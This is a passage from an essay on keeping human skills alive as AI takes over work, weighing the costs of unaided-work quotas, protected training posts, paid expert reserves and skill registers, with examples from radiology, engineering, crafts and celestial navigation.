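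AI may be unavailable when people most need to relearn a skill. During a short outage, it can help only through what it has already taught them. A hospital could keep a copy of an older system on its own computers, which would help if the supplier went out of business or cut off the service. The copy would be much less useful if the hospital had stopped using the AI because of a fault, since the older version might have the same fault.

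AI is least suitable as the only teacher for people who will have to judge its work. If the system misses one kind of tumour, people trained on it may learn to miss it too, and their agreement with the system would then look like evidence that both were right. Go players are safer because the result of a game doesn't depend on how the AI rates the moves. Medical trainees could get some of the same protection by practising on old scans of patients who were later diagnosed from a tissue sample. AI could choose the scans and explain the anatomy, and trainees would check their answers against the tissue diagnosis.

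An archive of such cases would be worth building while there are still experts to comment on them. It could include recordings of people working through difficult cases, including their mistakes, and AI could help trainees search it. Like the Fogbank records, though, the archive would leave out anything nobody had noticed was important.

### What it would cost to keep enough people

Regular unaided work is probably the cheapest way to keep existing practitioners in practice. In a programme that screens 50,000 women a year for breast cancer, having two radiologists read one mammogram in ten without AI would add about 4,400 readings a year compared with the Swedish trial's method. That is less than half of one radiologist's annual work. At the trial's detection rates, the radiologists would also find about seven fewer cancers a year at screening. The programme could avoid most of that harm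 by showing the radiologists the AI's marks after they had recorded their own opinions.

Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough to maintain a skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, with the same strength of forgetting as in the earlier examples, someone who does 10% of the work unaided ends up with a skill of only 0.05 out of 1. Keeping a skill of 0.8 would require doing almost 90% of the work unaided. Real forgetting may be much slower, and the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether unaided skill falls at all. Neither compared different amounts of unaided work, so a hospital would have little evidence for setting a quota.

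Protected training posts cost more, but they are the only one of these measures that adds young practitioners. The firm in the earlier example loses $50,000 on each beginner it trains, so a grant of slightly more than that would make training worthwhile. A profession of 100,000 engineers needs about 3,300 beginners a year, so the grants would cost about $165 million a year, or $1,650 per working engineer. The money would be wasted if the beginners spent their time approving AI's work, so the grant would have to depend on what they could do without AI.

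The evidence for such posts comes mostly from crafts. Since 2019, Heritage Crafts has funded 79 projects by people who wanted to learn or pass on an endangered craft, and several crafts have become less endangered. Those people were already keen, so some would probably have learned or taught their craft without a grant, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

A paid reserve, whose members only practise and teach, is the most expensive way to keep a given number of people ready. At $150,000 a year each, 200 people would cost $30 million a year and 5,000 would cost $750 million. If 5,000 working practitioners each spent a tenth of their time working without AI, the cost would be at most $75 million a year, and less if that work was useful. A full-time reserve makes more sense for skills that people can't practise in their ordinary jobs, or for the few experts who check an AI and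 need to be independent of the hospital that uses it.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes tasks, monitoring AI rigorously can be so expensive that it is cheaper to use people. Employers would then have a financial reason to keep some practitioners working, and nobody would need to maintain them as a reserve.

A reserve of experts can also die out. In the early 1980s a retired Navy captain, Terry Carraway, founded a group to keep celestial navigation alive and stay in touch with those who had taught it, in case the country ever had to shut GPS down. The group had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002, four years before the fleet stopped its own training. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway told Military Times. There were too few younger people to replace them.

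A register of practitioners could give some warning that a skill is running short of people. The first Red List of endangered crafts covered more than 165 crafts on a grant of £7,650, less than £50 per craft. Craftspeople supplied much of the information. Historic Environment Scotland's *Risk register in development to tackle heritage skills crisis* describes a similar plan to count the people who can look after Scotland's old buildings. A register for radiologists or engineers would also have to record each person's age and when they last did the work without AI.
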